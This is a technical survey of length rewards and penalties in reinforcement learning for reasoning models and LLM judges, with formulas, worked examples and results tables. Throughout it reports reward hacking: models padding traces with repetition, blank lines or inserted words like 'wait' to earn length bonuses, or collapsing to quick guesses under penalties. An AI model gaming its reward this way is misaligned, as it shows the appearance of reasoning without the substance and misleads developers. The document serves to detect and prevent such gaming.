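Here r₀ is the reward at zero length and r_L is the value it approaches as the output nears the limit of 14,336 tokens. As length increases, the reward falls from +2 to +1 for right answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. Any output that reaches the limit gets −10.

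| Tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 |

Tripling the length from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens lowers the reward by 0.7 points if the answer is right and raises it by 7.1 if the answer is wrong. Even if the extra text does nothing for accuracy, writing more increases the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%. This reward would therefore encourage padding in a judge with 80% accuracy, although it appears to favor short answers.

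The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable. With enough training, though, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating text. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of trying another approach, became less frequent.

They countered this with a penalty on repeated n-grams. If a run of 40 consecutive tokens has already occurred in the output, every token in the later copy gets −0.05. At its steepest, the cosine reward adds only about 0.001 per extra token to a wrong answer's score, so copying a paragraph loses far more reward than the extra length adds. With the penalty, outputs were shorter and the model did better on the test benchmarks.

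The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens themselves than when deducted from the whole output's reward. Yeo and colleagues used PPO, which can assign a reward to individual tokens, unlike the usual form of GRPO. The penalty applies only to exact repeats, so a model can avoid it by changing one word in every run of 40 tokens.

### Paying for every extra token

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried a simpler reward that rises in a straight line:

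$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} \pm 1$$

The last term is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because even the longest wrong answer scores at most 0. But when a group's outputs are all correct or all wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO enlarges these differences just as it did for the judge's 0.2 bonus. Since outputs rarely have exactly the same length, nearly every such group pushes the model to write more.

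The reward lengthened outputs more than any other method in the comparison. A growing share of outputs hit the token limit before giving an answer, and accuracy fell. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran this reward with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and 52.9% of outputs were cut off by step 54.

Chen, Min and colleagues also encouraged length without rewarding it directly. They trained only on questions where the right answers were longer than the wrong ones, or on each question's longest right answer and shortest wrong answer. They also tried excluding truncated outputs from training. Each of these methods made outputs longer and hurt performance.

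The exception was a reward for using words such as "wait", "verify" and "however", capped at 20 uses. It lengthened outputs without the same loss of accuracy. The cap may have helped, or the words may have prompted useful checks, but a model could earn the full reward by inserting 20 such words throughout its reasoning.

Chen, Min and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to longer outputs, not the reverse. Their results fit this view, although much of the damage came from outputs that never finished. A length reward that kept outputs well below the limit would be a fairer test.

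### Filler in short traces

The verification task in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* resembles judging more closely, because the model reasons and then gives a label. A reward that rose with length kept the reasoning from collapsing, but the model filled the context with repetitive nonsense and its accuracy fell sharply. In a later attempt, the model wrote coherent filler and then guessed.

The eventual solution was to pay the bonus only for correct answers and to stop increasing it at a target length. One way to write such a reward is:

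$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^*]\left(1 + \beta \min\left(\frac{L}{L_{\text{target}}},\, 1\right)\right)$$

The cap removes the reason to write beyond the target, but padding up to the target still raises the reward, even when the bonus requires a correct answer. Suppose β is 0.2 and a judge is right 80% of the time however much it writes. Padding every trace to the target would raise its average reward from 0.80 to 0.96, while a concise check that raised accuracy to 85% would increase the reward only to 0.85. Doing both would give the highest reward, 1.02.

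Chart-RVR trained small models to read charts and gave 1 point for an output of 150 to 400 tokens, the same as for a correct answer. Some models reached the minimum by adding blank lines or repeating identical steps. This usually happened early in training, and some runs never recovered.

Sinha and colleagues responded by giving half a point for 100 to 149 tokens and the full point for 150 or more, so that the models could lengthen their reasoning gradually. They also gave no points to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row, which prevents that kind of padding but not repeated steps. Every reinforcement learning version they tested included the length reward, so their results don't show whether it improved accuracy.

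A minimum length caused similar repetition in Mule and colleagues' judge of research ideas.

### A length reward that improved accuracy

Xin and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems without using the correct answers at all. The format reward gave 1 point if the final answer was in the required box and was valid mathematics, whether or not it was right. The length reward rose to a peak and then fell:

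$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x - p}{1 - p}\right)^2, & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

Here x is the output's length as a share of the maximum, and p is the value of x at which the reward peaks, normally 0.5. The reward is 0 for an empty output, 1 at the peak and −1 at the maximum length. An output in the wrong format can receive a total reward of at most 0.

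The first two columns below show average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks, and the difference between them is the effect of the length reward. The third column is for ordinary training on correct answers.

| Model | Format only | Format and length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
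| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra training | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

Adding the length reward raised the average for all six models, four of them by more than two points. Some of the Qwen models may have seen the test questions, so Xin and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three benchmarks they considered free of this problem. The length reward raised its average there from 14.6% to 18.8%.

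The individual gains are less certain than the overall pattern. AIME 2024, one of the three main benchmarks, has only 30 questions, so two more correct answers raise the average across all three by 2.2 points. Xin and colleagues also tried a reward with the same peak but straight sides instead of curved ones, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0%, slightly below its score with the format reward alone. They take this as a sign that the exact formula doesn't matter much. It could equally mean that part of the 5.2-point gain from the curved version was luck.

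Xin and colleagues measured repetition by the length of the longest passage that occurs twice, as a share of the output. In the model trained with the length reward, repetition fell sharply in the first 15 steps and then stayed low. It also fell in the model they trained on correct answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the length reward. It fell mainly because both models stopped writing their final answer box over and over.

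It also did not prevent all padding. On a problem about two dog walkers, the model kept getting x = 0, which the question ruled out. It wrote that it would solve the problem "step by step again" and repeated the same lines of algebra several times.

### Why the shape of the reward matters

The clearest evidence comes from Xin and colleagues' experiments that changed only where the reward peaked. With the peak at 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the maximum length, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 55.4% and 57.4%. With the peak at 100%, the reward never fell as outputs got longer, so they quickly grew towards the limit and many were cut off, as with the straight-line reward. With the peak at 10%, outputs kept shrinking and accuracy eventually declined.

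| Reward | Where extra length stops paying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 120 tokens | Same agreement, lower F1 |
| Straight line | Only at the limit | Truncated outputs and lower accuracy |
| Cosine | Only at the limit, for wrong answers | More stable length, then repetition on hard questions |
| Chart-RVR | 150 tokens | Blank lines and repeated steps early in training |
| Rise and fall | 40–80% of the maximum | Higher accuracy, with some repetition |

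A length reward seems less likely to do damage if it stops rising well before the limit, but that alone doesn't prevent padding. Chart-RVR's reward did stop rising, but its small models didn't reliably write out their reasoning to begin with, and they could reach 150 tokens more quickly with blank lines than with useful steps. The target also has to be a length that the model can fill with useful reasoning.

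This is harder to arrange for a judge than for a mathematics model. A competition problem can usefully take a thousand tokens, whereas a judge may have nothing more to add once it has found a wrong date. A single length target for all pairs would reward padding on the easy ones. If a judge's traces have collapsed, it is probably safer to start with example traces, as Mule and colleagues did, or to reward specific checks that a program can confirm.

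### Detecting padding

Take this invented trace, which has 40 words if each year counts as one:

> Response A gives the wrong founding year, 1775. Response B gives the right year, 1776. Response B is more specific and more useful. Overall, response B offers greater detail and practical value.

**Repeated n-grams.** The trace contains 37 runs of four consecutive words. Five of them, all in the fourth sentence, repeat an earlier run, so the repetition rate is 5/37, or 14%. If each word were one token, a version of Yeo and colleagues' penalty with four-token runs would deduct 0.05 for each of the eight words in that sentence, or 0.40 in total, which is twice the JudgeLRM length bonus. The original 40-token setting would deduct nothing here and is probably too long for most judges' traces.

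The longest repeated substring is the eight-word sentence, which makes up 20% of the trace. This measure finds one large copied block well, but it can miss many small repetitions.

**Compressibility.** A compression program such as gzip replaces the second copy of a passage with a short reference to the first, so repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. Compression also catches blank lines and repeated templates. Longer texts tend to compress better, so the comparison should use excerpts of equal length. A 40-word trace is too short for the result to mean much.

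All three methods miss the last sentence, which repeats the two before it in different words. They can also raise false alarms, because a judge has to name the responses and criteria repeatedly and may quote a response that is itself repetitive, like the first set of study notes on American history. Removing quotations before measuring helps with repetition in the quoted text.

**Deletion.** The most direct test is to remove a passage and have the judge give its verdict from what remains. The last three sentences all state a preference for response B, so they need to go together. Otherwise, the remaining ones would simply give away the verdict. Suppose these are the results:

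| What the judge keeps | Words | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 40 | 0.95 |
| The two sentences about dates | 15 | 0.94 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 |

The judge needed the dates, but the other 25 words added almost nothing. The empty trace is an important control because if the judge also chose B with a probability of 0.94 with an empty trace, the pair would be too easy to show which parts of the trace mattered.

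Deleting a passage can also leave the verdict unchanged even when the passage isn't padding. A second check of a date, for example, changes nothing when the first was right, but it might correct the verdict on another pair. A better test is to delete the same kind of passage, such as closing summaries, from a few hundred traces and count how many verdicts change. If almost none do, the judge doesn't need those passages, although a person reading its rationale still might.

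During training, a rising repetition rate matters more than a high one. The trend should be compared with that of a run without a length reward, since Xin and colleagues' repetition measure fell in both of their runs. Padding can also appear without a length reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes "stalling tokens", repetitive thoughts and useless self-corrections from models trained for accuracy and consistency.

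Simple counts can be misleading evidence about padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audits a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. Its correct answers averaged 6.5 lines and its incorrect ones 5.5, and a larger share of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The paper reasonably concludes that the model wasn't just adding empty lines. But the reward stopped at three lines, so padding an answer that already had six earned nothing more. The comparison also mixes questions of different difficulty and counts repeated arithmetic the same as new arithmetic.

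*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, suggests looking for padding in two more places, the end of the output and easy questions. Under a loose format rule, the model added meaningless text at the end of its outputs, which grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Requiring the output to stop right after its closing tag prevented this. Outputs also kept getting longer on simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. To check a judge for this second problem, a developer can set aside a few hundred pairs that it always gets right and plot the length of its traces on them during training. Accuracy can't improve on those pairs, so a steady increase in length is a strong sign of padding.

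## Limiting length without losing accuracy

A developer whose judge writes too much can limit its output length during training. The limits range from a hard cap to a rule that skips the reasoning when the judge's first verdict is confident. All of them save tokens, but a model can meet most of them by reasoning less carefully. Much of the evidence again comes from models that solve math problems.

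### A hard cap

The simplest limit gives no reward to an output longer than a maximum:

$$R = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[c = c^*], & L \le L_{\max} \\ 0, & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Length doesn't affect the reward below the cap, so the judge isn't penalized for useful checks. But a correct verdict that runs even one token over the cap gets the same reward as a wrong one. When a pair takes more tokens to judge than the cap allows, guessing within the cap therefore has a higher expected reward than finishing the reasoning.

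Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, used a cap to rescue a stalled training run. Their judge reads an image, a question and two to four responses, and picks the best response. They first trained it to imitate long traces from a text-only reasoning model, then applied GRPO with this reward:

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Imitation made the judge's outputs much longer, but reinforcement learning then brought only marginal improvement. The accuracy reward on validation data rose steadily, while the format reward levelled off or fell after a few steps. When Pi and colleagues read the outputs that failed on format, they found repetitive text and reasoning that was too long or never ended. They suspect the base model had seen too little long text in its original training.

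They then set the whole reward to zero for any output longer than 1,024 (presumably tokens), the limit that worked best of those they tried. Both rewards began to climb steadily.

The weights in the reward may explain why this helped. Suppose a group has three correct, well-formatted judgments, one wrong but well-formatted judgment, and one that picks the right response but exceeds the cap and breaks the format. Without the cap, that last judgment receives a reward of 0.9 and an advantage of +0.28, so training makes it more likely. With the cap, its reward falls to 0 and its advantage to −1.33.

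On VL-RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers about images, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 70.3% after imitation and 75.5% after reinforcement learning. Pi and colleagues compare capped and uncapped training only by their reward curves, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the cap.

### Penalizing only the excess

A gentler limit sets a budget B and subtracts a little for each token beyond it:

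$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^*] - \gamma \max(0,\, L - B)$$

A model can still pad up to the budget for free, but a long, correct judgment keeps most of its reward.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, compared this one-sided penalty with two alternatives. They were building a model for English and eight Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI, and in an unreleased experiment they trained it against a judge. They wanted to control the length of the policy's reasoning, not the judge's. The judge saw only the policy's final responses, so its scores did not constrain the length of the reasoning, which drifted.

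The first attempt rewarded the shortest trace. The policy's average reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, but its score from the judge improved, so a developer watching only that score would have thought the run was successful.

They then tried a two-sided ramp, which penalizes reasoning for being shorter or longer than a target. The simplest such penalty is γ|L − T|, where L is the length of the reasoning and T is the target. The ramp stopped the reasoning from disappearing but still shortened it by 60%, and the policy lost more than 25 points on AIME. A two-sided target pushes every trace towards the same length, including traces for problems that need much longer reasoning.

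Raj and colleagues kept a design that penalizes only traces longer than a generous budget. The judge-trained model they went on to evaluate gained 2.7 points in mathematics overall, so this penalty seems to have avoided damaging accuracy.

### How penalties make a model stop reasoning

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a length penalty can fail. In length collapse, outputs shrink sharply while the reward keeps rising, until the model gives answers with almost no reasoning. In training collapse, the reward falls along with the length.

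One of the penalties they tested comes from Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It compares each output with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

The reward includes a weighted length term, λ, which is highest for the shortest answer and negative for long ones. Right answers always receive this term, but wrong answers receive it only when it is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus.

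Penalizing long wrong answers can teach a model to write less on questions it can't yet solve. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, of 100 and 900 tokens. The short one loses no reward, and the long one loses half the length penalty's weight. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, as if only the short answer had been right.

Wang and colleagues trained three models with several rewards and averaged the results over five benchmarks. These are the averages for two of the models:

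| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 745 | 39.3% | 697 | 15.9% |
| With the cosine reward | 463 | 33.7% | 9 | 9.5% |
| With the Kimi 1.5 penalty | 424 | 35.9% | 98 | 13.3% |
| With a conciseness score | 597 | 42.5% | 425 | 16.4% |

The cosine reward led Yeo and colleagues' model to repeat itself on hard questions, but it cut Llama's output to nine tokens. Evidently it can lengthen or shorten responses, depending on its settings and the model.

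On GPQA, which has four options per question, the nine-token model scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, so guessing without reasoning on a difficult pair earns it more reward than it would on a four-option question, and the collapse is harder to spot in its accuracy.

The last row shows Wang and colleagues' own method. A small model scores each solution's conciseness from 0.1 to 1, and the reward is:

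$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\bigl(1 + \alpha\, k\,(s + d)\bigr)$$

Here k is the conciseness score, s shrinks as training goes on, and d is larger for questions the model usually gets right. A wrong answer gets no reward however concise it is, so the model no longer gains from brevity when every answer in a group is wrong.

The accuracy gain is less certain than the token savings. For Qwen, 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from five more correct answers on AMC-23, a 40-question competition set, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. The conciseness scorer is also a new model that the policy may learn to exploit by writing whatever scores highly.

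### Penalizing only correct outputs

The same protection is available without a second model. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyze a common version:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L, & \text{correct} \\ 0, & \text{incorrect} \end{cases}$$

This reward favors the shortest way to be right, including a lucky guess. It also makes a correct output worth less on items that need more reasoning. If p is the share of a group's outputs that are correct and $\bar{L}$ is their average length, a correct output's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is:

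$$A_i = (1 - p) - \gamma\,(L_i - p\,\bar{L})$$

Suppose γ is 0.0005 and correct judgments average 800 tokens. On an easy pair that the judge always gets right, a judgment of average length loses nothing. On a hard pair that the judge gets right only a quarter of the time, a correct judgment of the same length loses 0.0005 × (800 − 200) = 0.30 of its 0.75 advantage. Peng and colleagues call this dilution, because the wrong outputs lower the length against which the correct ones are compared, here from 800 tokens to 200.

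Dilution reduces the credit for being right, but it doesn't strengthen the preference for short outputs. Two correct judgments in the same group still differ by γ times their difference in length, regardless of p. Peng and colleagues' ablation fits this reading. When they put the wrong outputs back into the comparison, their model wrote more on MATH-500 (3,973 tokens compared with 3,248).

### One judgment under three penalties

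For example, a judge might compare two lists of fourteen dated events that are identical except for one wrong date. Guessing might take 40 tokens and be right 50% of the time, comparing the lists' general quality might take 400 tokens and be right 55% of the time, and checking every date might take 1,100 tokens and be right 80% of the time.

The three rewards are a hard cap at 1,024 tokens, the penalty on every token of a correct output with γ = 0.0005, and a penalty at the same rate that applies to correct outputs only beyond 600 tokens. The expected rewards are:

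| Approach | Accuracy | Hard cap | Every token | Excess only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, 40 tokens | 50% | 0.50 | **0.49** | 0.50 |
| Compare generally, 400 tokens | 55% | **0.55** | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Check every date, 1,100 tokens | 80% | 0.00 | 0.36 | **0.60** |

A different output scores highest under each penalty. The hard cap rules out the only method that finds the error reliably, and the penalty on every token makes guessing the best choice. The full check scores highest only under the penalty on excess length, and only if γ is no larger than about 0.0006.

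On an easier pair, where the 400-token comparison is right 90% of the time and the full check 92%, all three rewards are higher for the 400-token comparison. Testing a penalty only on easy pairs would therefore miss the problem.

### Adjusting the limit to the difficulty

Peng and colleagues scale the penalty by how often the model gets the item right. They compare each correct output only with the other correct ones. Its length, measured in standard deviations from their average, passes through a sigmoid to give a score s between 0 and 1, where longer outputs score higher. The total advantage is:

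$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{N}\,(s_i - \bar{s}_{-i})$$

Here n of the N outputs are correct, and the last term is the average score of the other correct outputs. Length counts a quarter as much when two of eight outputs are correct as when all eight are. Incorrect outputs get no length term.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation with this method, called DDCA, and compared it with two simpler set-ups:

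| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

DDCA saved tokens on both benchmarks without a clear loss of accuracy. The fixed penalty hurt accuracy mostly on the easy grade-school problems, where it removed more than three quarters of the text. A developer who checks only hard problems for over-compression could miss this.

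Limiting length can also lower accuracy on hard items. When Peng and colleagues removed the scaling by difficulty but kept the rest of DDCA, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. The AIME drop is about one and a half of the 30 problems per run, averaged over 16 runs.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, instead estimate a best length for each question. They assume that the lengths of all outputs, and of the correct ones, each follow a bell curve, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the correct outputs vary less, accuracy peaks at:

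$$L^* = \mu_2 - (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}$$

For example, if a judge's traces average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, and the correct ones average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, the estimate is 420 tokens. This estimate is rough because it comes from only eight outputs per question, so Hu and colleagues keep it within the range of those outputs' lengths.

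Correct outputs lose reward only for tokens beyond this length. The method also sets each group's penalty strength so that the longest correct output has an advantage of exactly zero. Training therefore never discourages a correct output just for being long.

The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation's average output across three mathematics benchmarks fell from 8,463 tokens to 5,382, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.5%. Hu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a symmetric version, which pushed short correct outputs up to the estimated length as well. It scored 60.2% with 5,530 tokens, while the one-sided version scored 61.9% with 5,169. The gap is small but consistent with Raj and colleagues' experience of two-sided targets.

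DDCA's penalty is strongest on easy items, where every output is correct. SmartThinker's penalty disappears on those items because it is proportional to the share of wrong outputs. SmartThinker would therefore not discourage padding on pairs that a judge always gets right, where cutting it is safest.

### Using the shortest correct output as a guide

Another approach uses the shortest correct output in each group as evidence of how much reasoning the item needs. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, give every correct output a bonus, which is largest for the shortest output and falls to a small minimum for the longest. Reasoning models rarely produce short traces by themselves, so the method also cuts the model's own traces at several points, adds a sentence telling the model to answer, and trains on the results.

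In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize longer outputs only for some of the tokens that come after the point where the shortest correct output ended, namely those the model was most uncertain about. These are often words like "wait" or "maybe", which tend to start another round of checking.

With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation wrote 52.9% less on four mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. Some of that gain probably comes from reinforcement learning itself, since Peng and colleagues trained the same model without a length penalty and raised its average by 3.1 points on similar benchmarks.

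Both teams also tested how much of a trace a model needs, using the same 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. When Han and colleagues kept the first 75% of each trace, over 90% of the correct answers stayed correct, and when they kept half, about three quarters did. Jiang and colleagues instead cut traces at moments of high uncertainty. Dropping everything after the last such moment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Where a trace stops seems to matter as well as how long it is, although the two measures differ slightly because accuracy also counts wrong answers that a cut happens to correct.

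For a pairwise judge, the shortest correct output is a poor reference for length. If two of the eight judgments in a group are quick guesses, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is right, and its length would become the standard for the others. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection for mathematics, where the shortest correct trace may be an outlier. A developer who wants such a reference could use the median length of the correct judgments, or require the shortest one to state the error the judge found.

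### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, avoid penalties altogether. Their judge, built on Qwen3-14B, gives a verdict immediately, and a program reads off the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Its confidence is:

$$c(x) = \bigl|\log P(A) - \log P(B)\bigr|$$

If the natural log-odds of the judge's preferred response reach a threshold, normally 5, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reconsiders both responses in writing and gives a final verdict. A value of 5 means the judge favors one response by about 148 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. Unlike the router described earlier, this gate needs no separate network.

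A judge that has committed to a verdict may just defend it. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues used each training pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B. The final verdict earned +1 if right and −1 if wrong, so the judge had to learn to overturn a wrong first verdict.

| When the judge reconsiders | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
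| Never | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| When confidence is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

The 82.9% average that Zhu and colleagues highlight comes from the version that always reconsiders. The gated version keeps about 70% of the gain from reconsidering, ranging from 83% on RewardBench to 61% on JudgeBench. The errors in JudgeBench are subtle, so the judge may more often be confident but wrong there, and the gated version does not reconsider confident verdicts. However, the shortfall on JudgeBench is only about nine pairs.

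The gate works only as long as confidence tracks accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement learning step does not reward the first verdict, so the judge gains nothing by being more certain. If a reward for short outputs also covered the first verdict, the judge could increase its reward by becoming overconfident and using fewer tokens.

### What to monitor during training

The score that training raises can keep improving while a model gets worse, as it did when the Indic model's reasoning disappeared. A steady average length can also hide traces that are far too short or far too long. These measurements are more informative:

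- **Length at both ends.** Track the shortest and longest 5% of traces as well as the average. A growing group of nearly empty traces is an early sign of length collapse, and a growing group of very long ones is what stalled MR. Judge.
- **Accuracy by difficulty.** Keep fixed sets of easy and hard labelled pairs and plot length and accuracy on each. The fixed penalty that Peng and colleagues tested hurt easy problems most, while a penalty without difficulty scaling hurt hard ones.
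- **Finished verdicts.** Count how many judgments reach a verdict within the token limit that the judge will have in use. Raj and colleagues' own judge scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, but only 83.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some judgments ended before the verdict.
- **A skill the reward can't see.** If a judge's scores train a policy whose reasoning is hidden, test the policy on problems with checkable answers. AIME revealed the damage from the two-sided ramp.
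- **Confident errors.** For a gated judge, record how often it skips reconsidering and how many of those verdicts are wrong. If the second number rises, the threshold needs to go up.

A score that combines accuracy and length can rank a judge that guesses above one that is usually right. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a score that divides the square of accuracy by the average number of tokens. A pairwise judge that is right 85% of the time and uses 500 tokens scores 0.0014, while one that guesses in 10 tokens and is right half the time scores 0.025, about 17 times as much.

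A safer measure from the same survey is the share of outputs that are both correct and no longer than k tokens. A developer can plot it for several values of k, such as 250, 500 and the full limit. If all the lines rise or hold steady, the judge is reaching correct verdicts sooner. If the line for 250 tokens rises while the one for the full limit falls, the judge is losing accuracy to save tokens, and the penalty is too strong.

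## Comparing responses with length held equal

A developer who has limited a judge's own reasoning still has to check how the judge treats the length of the responses it reads. Suppose a judge picks the longer response in 60% of comparisons. That could be verbosity bias, or the longer responses could have been better 60% of the time. To tell which, the developer has to vary length without varying content, or compare responses of about equal length.

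### Ways to separate length from content

The simplest method keeps only pairs of responses with similar lengths, for example those that differ by less than 25%. It doesn't require generating new responses, but it discards data, and the remaining pairs may cover different kinds of questions from the full set.

Padding tests change the text directly. A developer could take the list of fourteen dated events from the history notes and add a sentence after each date saying that this was an important moment for the country. A judge that reliably picks the padded list is rewarding length. Padding that adds nothing is hard to write. A sentence on why 1776 mattered would help a student, so the judge would be right to prefer a list that included it.

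Truncation tests remove content instead. If the developer cuts the list after the sixth event, the judge should pick the full version. A judge that always picks the longer response would also pass this test, so truncation alone can't reveal verbosity bias.

Another design, from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,610 test pairs for judges that evaluate answers about images. Some pairs have a correct short solution and an incorrect long one, and others have the reverse, so always picking the longer response doesn't work. A harder group pairs a bare correct answer with a long, persuasive, incorrect solution. The short response is always right in that group, so a judge biased towards short text would score very well on it, and accuracy should be reported separately for each group.

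### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

A developer who has only ordinary comparisons can estimate the effect of length statistically. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It estimates how often the model would win if both responses were equally long, using a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

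$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here m is the model, b is the baseline and x is the prompt. The function σ turns the sum of three terms into a probability:

- **General preference**, θₘ − θ_b, is how much the judge favors the model over the baseline across all prompts.
- **Length** depends on Δ, how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation s of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ gives the strength and direction of the effect. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a response that is three standard deviations longer gets only about 30% more from this term than one that is one standard deviation longer.
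- **Difficulty** allows the model to gain or lose ground on hard prompts. γ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ values describe how each model responds to difficulty.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the developer sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose the general preference is 0.20, φ is 0.6, and the model's responses to two prompts are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.46 on each prompt.

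| Prompt | General preference | Length | Difficulty | Win probability | Without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0 | 66% | 55% |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.46 | −0.30 | 59% | 48% |

The model's win rate against the baseline falls from 62% to 51% across these two prompts, so nearly all of its lead disappears along with its extra length.

The regression doesn't show why longer responses win. φ is positive if the judge favors long text, but also if the model's longer responses are more complete. If the model almost always writes more than the baseline, the estimate for equal lengths is an extrapolation to cases that rarely occur. The method also corrects only the average and leaves each verdict unchanged, so it can't fix the individual scores that a policy learns from.

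The choice of length correction can change a real ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had three judges rank models on AlpacaEval and then corrected for length in two ways. The first kept only the prompts where a model's response was within 25% of the baseline's length. The second fitted a simpler logistic regression for each model.

Qwen3-Next-80B ranked above the larger Qwen3-235B before correction for length. It also wrote longer responses, but it stayed ahead under both correction methods with all three judges, so length doesn't explain its lead. Qwen3-235B ranked above Claude Opus 4.5 before correction, and its responses averaged 2,577 characters against 1,471 for Claude. Once Ayyagari controlled for length, which of those two models ranked higher depended on the judge and the method.

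The two corrections can disagree even with the same judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts where their responses were similar in length, but the regression put Flash ahead by 86.3% to 85.4%, which is close enough to treat as a tie.

### Why filler and truncation belong together

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combined padding and truncation in one experiment, using judgments from April to June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, at sentence boundaries to about 40% of their length.

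The score for filler is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer response minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. If a judge picks the longer response 32 times, picks the shorter one 10 times and calls 8 ties, its score is (32 − 10)/50, or +0.44. These are the results with a plain prompt:

| Judge | Preference for longer text, filler pairs | Accuracy, truncated pairs |
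|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

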